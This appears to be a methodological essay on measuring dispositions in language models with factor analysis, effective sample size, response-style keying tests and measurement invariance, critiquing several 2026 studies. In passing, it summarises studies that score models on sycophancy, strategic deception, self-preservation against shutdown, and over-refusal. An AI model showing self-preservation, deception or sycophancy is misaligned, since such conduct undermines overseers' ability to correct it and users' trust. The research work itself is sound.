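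| Session with a fixed prompt | Chance in generating the text | The scores are repeatable |

Models differ in ways that chance does not explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as arousal and morality, five times each. On average, 32.1% of the variance came from differences between words that the models agreed on, and 16.9% came from individual models rating particular words differently from the rest. The remainder was variation between runs and each model's general tendency to rate high or low. A model's departures from the consensus on 13 scales also helped predict its departures on the remaining one, explaining 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as other models' departures did.

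Running the same model at different settings adds rows to a dataset but may not add much variation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations for refusal of harmful requests. These were 16 models at up to four sampling settings each, and nearly all the variation in estimated safety was between models (an intraclass correlation of 0.997 out of 1). Other settings can matter more, as "thinking" did in Wang and Zhang's voting study.

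Across repeated sessions with one fixed prompt, $\eta$ doesn't vary, because the model and the prompt are the same each time. The answers differ only because the model picks words partly at random. If each item is asked in a fresh conversation, run 7 of the antibiotics item is no more connected to run 7 of the knuckles item than to run 12 of it. The expected covariance between the items is therefore zero, and 10,000 runs would only estimate that zero more precisely.

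When one session contains all six items, the answers can covary because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next. A session that begins with agreement may then continue with it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that very high consistency between items can be a sign that the model is producing a coherent narrative instead of answering each item independently. A factor found in such data may describe how answers influence one another within a conversation.

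The workflow distinguishes the *unit of observation*, which is one response, from the *experimental unit*, the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently, and the *unit of analysis*, the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. Twenty sessions of 40 items produce 800 responses but only 20 independent units, and analysing all 800 as independent is *pseudoreplication*. A researcher can use those 20 sessions to estimate how precisely a study has measured one model's average under one prompt. To compare models, the researcher can average each model's sessions into one score. With fewer than about five models, the workflow recommends drawing conclusions only about the models tested.

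### Two designs for a framing study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the anxious framing shifts the same disposition in several models. The researcher could treat the models as respondents and the prompt conditions as groups, or treat personas or sessions as respondents and the models as groups. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | Models as respondents | Personas or sessions as respondents |
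|---|---|---|
| Data | 60 models under each prompt | 200 personas in each of P, Q and R under each prompt |
| Groups | Two: neutral and framed | Six: each model under each prompt |
| What the factor describes | Differences between models | Differences between personas, as each model portrays them |
| Latent shift | One average over all the models | A separate estimate for P, Q and R |
| Possible generalisation | To similar models | To similar personas in P, Q and R |

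When each model is a respondent, every model appears in both groups, so the analysis has to pair each model's two sets of scores instead of treating them as separate samples. This design suits claims about models in general, but the average shift can hide differences between models. If the models were averaged into one group of 60, it would be hard to tell those that shift in general, like P in the constructed example, from those that only become more comforting, like Q.

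With personas as respondents, each model has its own loadings, and the researcher can check whether P and Q share a pattern. This requires the personas to differ on the same disposition that the framing changes. A model may endorse false claims when playing an agreeable character because such characters agree with people in its training text. An anxious user could raise endorsement for another reason, and the persona loadings would then provide little information about the framing. There are also still only three models, even with 1,200 rows of data.

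Sessions can replace personas in this design only if something besides chance varies between them, such as the conversation that comes before the items.

### Related models count for less

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so each additional one provides less new information than a model from elsewhere. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent respondents that would estimate an average equally well:

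$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of respondents, $m$ is the number in each family, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two members of the same family. Every respondent counts in full when $\rho$ is 0, and each family counts as a single respondent when $\rho$ is 1.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues' 61 configurations belong to five families, an average of $m$ = 12.2 per family. At $\rho$ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 61/(1 + 11.2 × 0.5), or about nine. The next table compares this study with Wang and Zhang's and with *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), a questionnaire study of models from 17 developers.

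| Sample | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 configurations, 5 families | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| 82 models, 11 families | 50 | 19 | 12 |
| 25 models, 17 families | 24 | 20 | 18 |

At $\rho$ = 0.5, the 25 models provide slightly more information than the 82. These figures are somewhat too high because the formula assumes families of equal size. The five families in the first row have 12, 5, 24, 16 and 4 configurations. Replacing $m$ with the sum of the squared family sizes divided by $n$ (16.7) reduces the estimate from nine to about seven.

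The right value of $\rho$ depends on the outcome. For a framing claim, it is the correlation between the *contrasts* of related models, which may differ from the correlation between their scores under one prompt. The voting study suggests that this correlation can be substantial, since the effect was total in Mistral's models and small in DeepSeek's. The formula ignores similarities between families, which may resemble one another because developers train on much of the same public text. The formula is also exact only for averages, so it is a rough guide to how well a sample can estimate loadings.

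### A questionnaire for 25 models

Contreras's study used language models as respondents. Earlier studies had found that models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly, but those questionnaires were written for people. Contreras wrote 240 statements about behaviours that vary between language models, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Each model rated each statement from 1 to 5, 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

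A factor analysis of the first 15 runs produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The five-factor solution kept 100 of the 240 items. The preregistered rule gave 19 factors, most of them apparently minor effects of the method. Contreras chose five, partly by judgement, after comparing solutions on fit, replicability and ease of interpretation.

To avoid pseudoreplication, Contreras gave each run a weight of 1/15, so that each model counted once. The factors from the other 15 runs were nearly the same. The measure of similarity was *Tucker's φ*, which compares two lists of loadings, $a$ and $b$:

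$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 \sum_j b_j^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the loadings are proportional, and by convention two factors are treated as the same if the value is 0.95 or more. All five values were at least 0.957. But both halves contain the same 25 models, so this agreement shows that random variation between runs had little influence. It provides no evidence that 25 other models would produce the same factors.

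Refitting with one developer's models left out at a time is a better test of that. In each of the 17 refits, at least 90 of the 100 items stayed on their original factor. The weakest result was for verbosity, where φ fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. That factor therefore depends heavily on one family. Contreras does not claim that the five factors are independent of the models chosen.

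The five-factor model also fitted the data poorly. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and conventionally should be at least 0.90 or 0.95, was 0.528 when each item could load on only one factor and 0.646 when items could load on several. Using only the six best items per factor raised the first value to 0.813. The index tends to fall as the number of items grows, and 25 language models are very few for 100 items, so these values don't rule out the five factors, but they do make the case for them depend on replication.

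More seriously, the factors mostly did not describe behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits. The average correlation between a model's self-ratings and the human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Ratings from three language model judges correlated much better with the human ratings, at 0.51, so the behavioural ratings were not just noise. Self-ratings correlated most with human ratings for verbosity (0.40), but self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

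If a framing moved all the items on one of these factors, that would therefore be evidence that models describe themselves differently, but only weak evidence that they behave differently. The items in the constructed example avoid this problem because they record whether a model endorses a claim, not whether it says it tends to behave a certain way.

### Personas in 37 models

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested personas as respondents against data from real people. In the human data, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about work performance, engagement and organisational change. Each of 37 models then answered as 100 of these employees, using a profile with 11 details such as age, education, job role and sector.

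The best model scored 0.81 out of 1 on an overall index of similarity to the human data. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89, and a statistical simulation fitted to the other 163 employees, with no language model involved, scored 0.82.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared the factors in the models' answers with the human ones. On the engagement questionnaire, the average φ was 0.859, but φ can be large by chance when all the loadings are positive. For example, the loadings 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a φ of 0.98 with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, even though the order of the items by strength is different.

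To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the item labels in each model's loadings, matched the factors to the human ones again and recalculated φ, 500 times. This is an *item-permutation null*. For engagement, the shuffled loadings had an average φ of 0.764, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance could explain. For work performance, the average φ was slightly lower, at 0.828, but the shuffled average was only 0.365, and all 30 models with a usable solution beat chance. A fixed cut-off for φ would miss this difference between the questionnaires. (Chance is a less likely explanation for Contreras's values, since about half of the statements were reverse-worded and most had little relation to any one factor.)

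When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran 30 personas 20 times each, the differences between personas were mostly stable. The median intraclass correlation for scale averages was 0.87, so persona data contain much more than sampling noise. To see which details mattered, they changed one detail of a profile and kept the rest. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with 0.33 for education level and 0.06 for gender. The human data had similar differences by role and no clear ones by gender.

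These shifts are responses to the text of the profile, so variation across personas measures how a model turns a description into answers. It omits much of what makes real respondents differ. Two employees with identical profiles can disagree about their work, but a model that receives the same profile twice will answer differently only by chance. Models also differ in how much they use a persona. If they barely use it, like the smallest models that Schwager and colleagues tested, there is very little variation across personas for a factor analysis to explain.

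Models also made the personas too coherent. By a common criterion, 33% of the pairs of subscales in the human data were too closely related to count as separate traits, compared with an average of 67% in the models' data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model reduces a detailed profile to a single impression, such as "hardworking", and applies it to everything. If they are right, a strong general factor in persona data may come from the way models play characters. Putting all 68 questions in one prompt could also contribute to the overlap. Giving each of the 12 subscales its own prompt changed scores by up to 1.26 standard deviations in Llama 4 Maverick, but the study did not test whether this reduced the overlap.

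### Differences between models and changes within one

Loadings estimated from 60 models describe how models differ from one another, whereas a framing changes something within each model. The two need not have the same structure, a problem psychologists have long discussed for people. In 2004, Peter Molenaar argued that results about differences between people apply to individuals only under conditions that psychology is very unlikely to meet (MATILDA, *Ergodicity in psychology*). The central condition is *ergodicity*, which *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) describes as one person followed over time showing the same statistical behaviour as many people measured on a few occasions.

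*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* summarises an example from Fisher and colleagues. In their data, people who felt more fear also avoided more situations. But within individuals over time, fear and avoidance were uncorrelated for some people and negatively correlated for a few.

Such discrepancies make sense if different causes operate at the two levels. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, a study of people who did cognitive tasks for about half a year, attributes variation within a person mainly to short-term processes and differences between people to much longer-term development. Similarly, differences between language models come mostly from training, while changes within one model with fixed settings come from the prompt.

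The following invented endorsement rates show how this could mislead a framing study.

| Model | Geography claims, neutral | Health claims, neutral | Geography claims, anxious | Health claims, anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Q | 20% | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| R | 30% | 30% | 25% | 50% |

Under either prompt, models that endorse more false claims about geography also endorse more about health, and the correlation is perfect. A factor analysis of many such models would find one disposition to endorse false claims, with the same loadings under both prompts. Yet in every model, the framing raises endorsement by 20 points for health and lowers it by 5 for geography. A shift in that disposition could not produce both changes. Comparing the loadings would not reveal them, because only the intercepts differ between the prompts.

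The same caution applies to Contreras's factors. Models that scored higher for boldness tended to score lower for responsiveness, with a correlation of −0.63, but a prompt that makes one model bolder would not necessarily make it less responsive.

A framing claim doesn't require full ergodicity. Adolf and colleagues distinguish ergodicity from measurement invariance across people and time, where the loadings, intercepts and error variances stay the same but people can still differ in how their latent states change. For language models, the corresponding requirement is that items relate to the disposition in the same way within each model as between models. The disposition could still vary much more with context in P than in Q.

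Checking this requires data from many contexts within each model. A researcher might write 200 opening conversations with users who differ in mood, expertise and insistence, then ask each of the six items in a separate copy of every conversation so that the answers can't influence one another. Running each copy 20 times would produce 24,000 responses per model. An endorsement rate of 30% would still have a standard error of about 10 percentage points in each context, but this noise is independent between items, so it weakens their correlations without creating a false factor.

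At least some of the contexts should vary in ways unrelated to the framing. If the 200 conversations differed only in how anxious the user was, the main factor would be the effect of anxiety, and the anxious framing would match it almost by definition. With more varied contexts, the researcher could estimate the loadings from conversations unrelated to anxiety, then check whether the anxious framing moves the items in proportion to those loadings.

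## Shared dispositions and shared response styles

Researchers can estimate loadings from any set of correlated behaviours, but the resulting factor may not be the disposition they intended to measure. A habit of agreeing, or a judge that favours one model's prose, can also make unrelated behaviours correlate.

### What the claim means

Models share a disposition if one latent variable, $\eta$, accounts for the correlations among their behaviours across situations and across models. A researcher who knows a model's $\eta$ cannot predict its answer on antibiotics any better by also knowing its answer on knuckles.

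Two more terms in the measurement model show what else could link the behaviours:

$$y_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta_i + b_i + s_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $b_i$ is the respondent's *response style*, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the content, and $s_i$ is the scorer's leniency towards that respondent's way of writing. If $\eta$, $b$ and $s$ vary independently, the covariance between two items is

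$$\text{Cov}(y_j, y_k) = \lambda_j \lambda_k \text{Var}(\eta) + \text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(s)$$

Any of the three terms can make the covariance positive. When all the loadings are positive and similar in size, a factor analysis gives much the same factor whichever term is responsible.

In the weaker sense of "shared", a framing moves the models' average scores in the same direction. If a framing adds 10 points to every item in every model, the averages rise but the covariances stay the same. A framing can therefore have the same direction of effect in models that have no common factor, and it can leave a factor they do share unchanged.

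### One factor in 37 behaviours

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found a very broad factor, with models that did well on one behaviour tending to do well on the others. The study tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy, strategic deception and privacy protection. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 5 for exemplary behaviour. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54. The first *principal component*, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between models, explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%.

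Petrova and Burden argue that several indicators agree on a single factor, including a Cronbach's α (a measure of internal consistency) of 0.978. But α depends only on the number of items $k$ and, for standardised scores, their average correlation $\bar{r}$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, α has to be about 0.98, so it adds no evidence beyond that correlation. Even an average correlation of 0.20 would give an α of 0.90.

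The sample is also small. By the formula for related models, with a within-family correlation of 0.5, these 24 models provide about as much information as 11 unrelated ones. The negative loading of self-preservation (−0.113), which Petrova and Burden emphasise, may be due to chance. Even if the 24 models were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.49 to 0.30.

The negative sign of that loading is also confusing. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. However, their rubric gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping a kill switch, so a high score means less self-preservation. The negative loading would therefore mean that models with better behaviour elsewhere were slightly worse at accepting shutdown. The data are too weak to support either interpretation.

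The reliance on a single judge is a more serious concern. The Claude judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score on 50 conversations, and judges from OpenAI and Google gave Claude models about the same advantage as it did. But the OpenAI and Google judges rescored only about 450 conversations, fewer than one for each combination of model and behaviour, which is too few to recompute the factor. The Claude judge and the human raters also seldom identified the same faults in a response (F1 = 0.11), even when their scores were close. The judge might therefore be scoring a general impression, which psychologists call a *halo effect*.

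Some evidence from essay scoring suggests that halo is no worse in language models than in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit, found that no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater using the same scoring instrument, though it treats the question as open. Human raters have halo effects too, so this doesn't rule out halo in the alignment scores.

The factor also correlates with capability, at 0.72 across the 19 models with a score on a general capability index, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variance in the factor. With so few models, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 16% to 78%. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that developers may train for all these behaviours at once. If the factor only reflects the amount of safety training, it does little to predict how a framing would affect any one model.

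### Three factors within each model

Comparing variants of one model mostly removes differences in capability. It also measures changes within a model, which are what a framing claim is about. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, made this comparison with Nemotron-3-Super-120B, Qwen3.5-9B, and the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. They pushed each model towards one of 24 traits at a time, using a system prompt, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, or reinforcement learning. They then scored each variant on all 24 traits.

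The factor analysis used 19 of the traits and 73 to 89 variants per model, and it produced three factors.

| Factor | Traits with the largest loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| Care | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
| Principle | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

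The factor names are shorthand for the traits in each row. Sixteen of the 19 traits had their largest loading on the same factor in all three models. Tucker's φ was at least 0.92 for every factor, whereas shuffled scores gave values above 0.58 only 5% of the time. Sycophancy grouped with narcissism and power-seeking rather than agreeableness, which a researcher might not have guessed from the names.

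This is better evidence for shared structure than a single component across 24 models, but the three models were not independent tests. Two are versions of the same model, and Hunter and colleagues used the same elicitation materials for all three. If the example answers for narcissism also sounded power-hungry, every model would learn both traits together. Hunter and colleagues filtered their questions to reduce this overlap, but acknowledge that no set of answers expresses only one trait. The number of factors also depends on which variants are included. With only the variants fine-tuned towards a high level of a trait (14 to 18 per model), the data supported just one or two factors.

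One judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored every response. A second judge ranked a sample of 1,200 responses similarly (correlation 0.92), so the factors are less likely to be a product of one judge's quirks. However, GPT-5.6-luna also supplied the reward in the reinforcement learning runs, so the variants trained in those runs may have learned to write in ways that it scores highly.

Hunter and colleagues also found a clear case of training on different traits shifting a model in a common direction, which they call *drift*. Whichever trait it targeted, fine-tuning tended to make Qwen3.5-9B claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and care less about the user. Across the three models, the average effect of training on other traits correlated at 0.58 with the effect of training on a new one. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift strongly resembled a return to the base model.

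Suppose a researcher fine-tuned these models on cooperative answers and found that they all became less caring. The change might have nothing to do with cooperation, since training on other traits could have the same effect. The researcher would need a control group trained on neutral answers, for the same reason a framing study needs neutral text.

Before the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average change for each elicitation method. This removes drift that is constant across runs, but not drift that grows with how much a run changed the model. Differences in drift between runs could therefore still explain some of the covariance between traits.

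Two behaviours can also change together without sharing a common factor. Fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by an average of 1.10 standard deviations on a log-odds scale, one of the largest side effects in the study, but self-preservation barely loaded on any factor. Large changes in two behaviours after the same intervention are therefore weak evidence that both express the same disposition.

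### When the common factor is a way of answering

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, anxiety, values and well-being. The questionnaires were written to measure different things, but the first component explained 47.1% of the variance in the models' scores. Its absolute correlation was above 0.50 with 32 of the 45 questionnaires.

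To find out what the component reflected, Plisiecki and colleagues had three annotators rate the content of 289 items. Items about inner life had more positive correlations with the component (a standardised coefficient of 0.233), while items that made the respondent look good had more negative ones (−0.406). High-scoring models would tend to accept a statement such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", which low-scoring models would tend to reject. The component therefore seems partly to reflect how readily models attribute experiences to themselves and how much they favour socially desirable answers.

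Results from a second prompt, which told models to answer as a typical human, support the first part of this interpretation. Models disagreed less on some items under that prompt, perhaps because they no longer had to decide whether to claim an experience for themselves. A score that gave more weight to those items correlated with the component at 0.864, though part of that correlation arises because both measures use the same answers to the neutral prompt.

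The six content ratings explained only 22.1% of the differences between items in how they correlated with the component, which leaves much about the component unknown. The 47.1% also applies to summary scores, not raw answers. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted each questionnaire's items by the first factor in the models' responses, so each summary reflected a major difference between models, whatever the questionnaire was designed to measure. Still, the result shows that questionnaires with little subject matter in common can share a large component.

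Behavioural tests can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues studied 61 configurations and found one dominant factor in refusals of harmful requests, which they attributed to a shared refusal mechanism. But every request in the benchmark was harmful, so refusing was always the safe response. A model that refused only harmful requests and one that refused almost any request would both score well.

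*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested 134 models on a broader set of eight safety benchmarks. A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly, whereas a three-factor model fitted well. A factor for refusal strictness had three benchmarks, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models refuse requests they should answer, at the other. Without OR-Bench-Hard, strict refusal would have been much harder to distinguish from general safety.

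Petrova and Burden's factor could have a similar explanation. Many of their scenarios reward a model for resisting the user, so a general habit of resistance would improve many scores at once. But their corrigibility scenarios test whether a model accepts valid corrections. Resistance alone would have given corrigibility a negative loading, and its loading was 0.468.

### The keying test

Questionnaires often mix *forward-keyed* items, where agreeing indicates more of a trait, with *reverse-keyed* items, where agreeing indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Higher neuroticism increases agreement with the first and decreases agreement with the second, while a habit of agreeing increases agreement with both.

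Let $\theta$ be a respondent's trait and $b$ its response style, both measured from the midpoint of the answer scale. Without noise, the respondent's average answers to forward and reverse items are

$$F = b + \theta \qquad\qquad R = b - \theta$$

Across respondents, the covariance of these averages is

$$\text{Cov}(F, R) = \text{Var}(b) - \text{Var}(\theta)$$

It is positive if the respondents differ more in style than in the trait, and negative if they differ more in the trait. If $b$ and $\theta$ are independent, both averages have variance $\text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(\theta)$, so their correlation is

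$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(b) - \text{Var}(\theta)}{\text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(\theta)}$$

Rearranging gives the share of variance that comes from style:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(b)}{\text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(\theta)} = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

For example, if style has a variance of 3 and the trait has a variance of 1, the correlation is 2/4 = 0.5 and the style share is 75%. Noise pulls the estimate towards 50%. If noise added a variance of 1 to each average, the correlation would be 2/5 = 0.4, and the formula would give a style share of 70%.

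The same averages give estimates for one respondent. Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its response style is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9 points towards agreement, and its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3. A researcher who used only the forward items would score the model at 4.2, clearly extraverted, while one who used only the reverse items, flipped so that a high score means extraverted, would score it at 2.4, slightly introverted.

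### Response style in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this test to 56 models and 20,993 people. Both groups answered a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, with nearly equal numbers of forward and reverse items for each trait.

| Respondents | Correlation between forward and reverse averages | Share due to style |
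|---|---|---|
| People | −0.82 to −0.69 | 9% to 16% |
| All 56 models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81% to 90% |
| The 51 models that varied their answers | +0.55 to +0.74 | 78% to 87% |

The ranges cover the five traits. Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to every item changes little. Negation does not explain the result either, because the correlations stayed nearly the same when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse items without a negation.

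These shares describe differences between models. A trait that all models had equally would contribute nothing to $\text{Var}(\theta)$, so a style share of 90% does not mean that style determines 90% of any one model's answers. In this study, though, the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale, so there is little sign of a strong shared trait.

Most of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models showed less response style than these, but still more than people did. Response style also does not account for every difference between models. The distinctive reactions to particular words that Kriegmair and Wulff found explained 4.8% to 34.0% of the variance, depending on the scale.

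Meyer and colleagues extended the analysis to 29 instruments, including tests of risk preference. When nearly all the items pointed the same way, their average correlation was 0.61, which would normally suggest a coherent trait. When the items were balanced, the average fell to about zero. Across the instruments, the correlation between the share of reversed items and answer consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

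The pattern also held for behavioural tasks such as choosing between gambles. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that tends to pick B will appear consistently risk-seeking. Recording choices instead of self-descriptions does not remove this bias unless the risky gamble is A in some items and B in others.

Meyer and colleagues do not know what causes the response style. A general tendency to please users would probably make most models lean towards agreement, but these models leaned in both directions. Social desirability is an unlikely cause because, with balanced items, its effect is scored as a trait rather than as style. A model that gives socially desirable answers will agree with "I care about others" and disagree with "I insult people", the same pattern real kindness would produce. Social desirability could therefore still account for a good deal of the variance attributed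 to traits.

### Do models lean towards yes?

People tend to agree with statements whatever their content, a response style called *acquiescence*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts. One prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, for example that a clause was valid, and another asked whether it disagreed. For English, the paper reports the reverse of acquiescence, a bias towards answering "no" whether that meant agreement or disagreement.

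The keying test gives a different result on Braun's own counts. A model with no bias towards either answer should have "yes" rates that average 50%, as with "Is that right?" and "Is that wrong?".

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
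| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models lean towards yes, and GPT-4o is close to neutral. Braun reached a different conclusion by comparing each count of "no" with the number of times the model had chosen the second option in a neutral question ("Valid" or "Void"). That comparison works for the "agree" prompt, where "no" means void. Under the "disagree" prompt, "no" means valid, so the count should be compared with choices of the first option. All five models answered "no" to that prompt less often than they had chosen the first option.

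The size of these leans is uncertain because Braun used one wording per condition. Some models might also have partly missed the "dis" in "disagree". A model that ignored it completely would give the same answers to both questions, and the keying test would count its usual rate of answering yes as a response style.

### When both too much and too little cause failure

The measurement model assumes that more of a disposition always pushes an item's score in one direction. This fails for some dispositions if the score records success. For example, a model might choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model will choose the $10 and a very reckless one will try for the $500, so neither will choose the second option.

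Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a model for such cases. In the standard two-parameter model of ability, the chance of success rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is the steepness and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Their two-sided version multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

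$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Success is likely when the disposition $\theta$ lies in the *ideal band* between $b_l$ and $b_u$. The constant $A$ makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the curves steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance of success is about 50% at each edge. If $b_u$ is infinitely high, too much of the disposition never causes failure, and the formula becomes the standard one.

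In the gambling example, $\theta$ is risk aversion, and the ideal band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic steepness of 1, the chance of success is 100% at $\theta = -1$, 54% at both −3 and 1, and 4% at 3. If a framing moved a model from −3 to 1, its disposition would change by four units while its success rate stayed the same. A linear analysis of that item would show no effect.

Recording which option the model chose would often avoid the problem, since the options can be ordered from reckless to cautious. The constructed example doesn't have this problem because its score is the rate of endorsement, not the rate of success.

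The two-sided model also reduces the need for many respondents. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 estimate each item's band from a written rubric, so they could estimate $\theta$ for one language model at a time. They used system prompts to push 12 models in seven steps along four dimensions, including risk aversion and introversion. For most combinations of model and dimension, the estimates had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the prompted levels, but there were exceptions, such as 0.12 for one model on introversion.

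There is weaker evidence that the bands help predict other behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which questions each model would get right, using ratings of the abilities each question demanded. Adding the propensity bands improved predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers used the bands of the questions, not each model's estimated $\theta$, so we can learn little from this gain about whether the estimates are useful.

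The method also depends on the accuracy of the bands. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 28 propensities and 8,376 items. When a language model estimated the bands without seeing the intended ones, it matched both edges exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level for 83.2%, on a seven-level scale. Every intended band extends to one end of the scale, so each item penalises either an excess or a deficiency, with half the items doing each. This works like balanced keying, because a model that is simply bad at the tasks will fail both kinds of item and will not appear to lean either way.

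### Combining balanced items with behaviour

Researchers need both balanced items and behavioural outcomes. Balanced items help to separate a disposition from a response style, and behavioural outcomes reduce the reliance on models' self-ratings. Contreras balanced many of the statements in the questionnaire for 25 models, but the self-ratings still had little relation to behaviour. Meyer and colleagues used behavioural tasks to measure choices, but the unbalanced tasks still counted a preference for a label as a preference for risk.

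In the constructed example, every claim is false, so a model that agrees with everything appears disposed to endorse falsehoods. The researcher could add true claims, such as "I think antibiotics don't work on colds. Is that right?" If the anxious framing raises agreement with true and false claims alike, P has become more likely to agree in general. If agreement rises only for false claims, a general tendency to agree cannot explain the effect, unless P already agreed with nearly all the true claims.

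General agreeableness can count as a response style or a disposition, depending on what a study claims. A tendency to agree with users is close to what many researchers mean by sycophancy, and it matters to users whatever its cause. Calling it a disposition would be a mistake only if the study described it as something narrower, such as a tendency to endorse comforting falsehoods.

Ruling out social desirability requires a different kind of item, in which the disposition being measured and the preference for attractive answers lead to different responses. For instance, a user could boast about overcharging an elderly customer and ask the model to approve. A model disposed to please the user will approve, while one disposed to make a good impression will object. Most sycophancy tests cannot separate resistance to flattery from a learned preference for answers that make a good impression, because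 correcting the user is both the honest answer and the one that looks best.

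## Measurement invariance and multi-group factor models

Balanced items and behavioural outcomes strengthen the case that a set of items measures a disposition. To support the claim that a framing shifted this disposition more in P than in Q, the items must also relate to the disposition in the same way in both models and under both prompts. Researchers usually check this by fitting one factor model to several groups of respondents at once and seeing which parameters can be the same in every group.

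### Meredith's definition

William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to language models. If $y$ stands for the item scores, $\eta$ for the disposition and $g$ for the group, the items are invariant when

$$F(y \mid \eta, g) = F(y \mid \eta)$$

for every value of $\eta$ and every group, where $F$ is the distribution of the scores. Anyone who knows a respondent's $\eta$ can then predict its scores no better by also knowing its group.

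In the constructed example, each combination of language model and prompt is a group, and the respondents within it might be personas. Suppose two of P's personas have the same $\eta$, but one gets the neutral prompt and the other the anxious prompt. If the antibiotics item is invariant, they endorse the claim equally often. If the second persona endorses it more often, the prompt must be affecting the score through something other than the disposition.

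Invariance only means that groups' scores are comparable. It does not require the scores to be equal, as Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. Groups can differ a great deal in $\eta$, and their scores will then differ too.

### Four levels

Researchers usually test the definition in stages, starting from a factor model in which every group has its own intercepts, loadings and error variances:

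$$y_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

Each level of invariance keeps the equalities of the level above it in the table and adds another.

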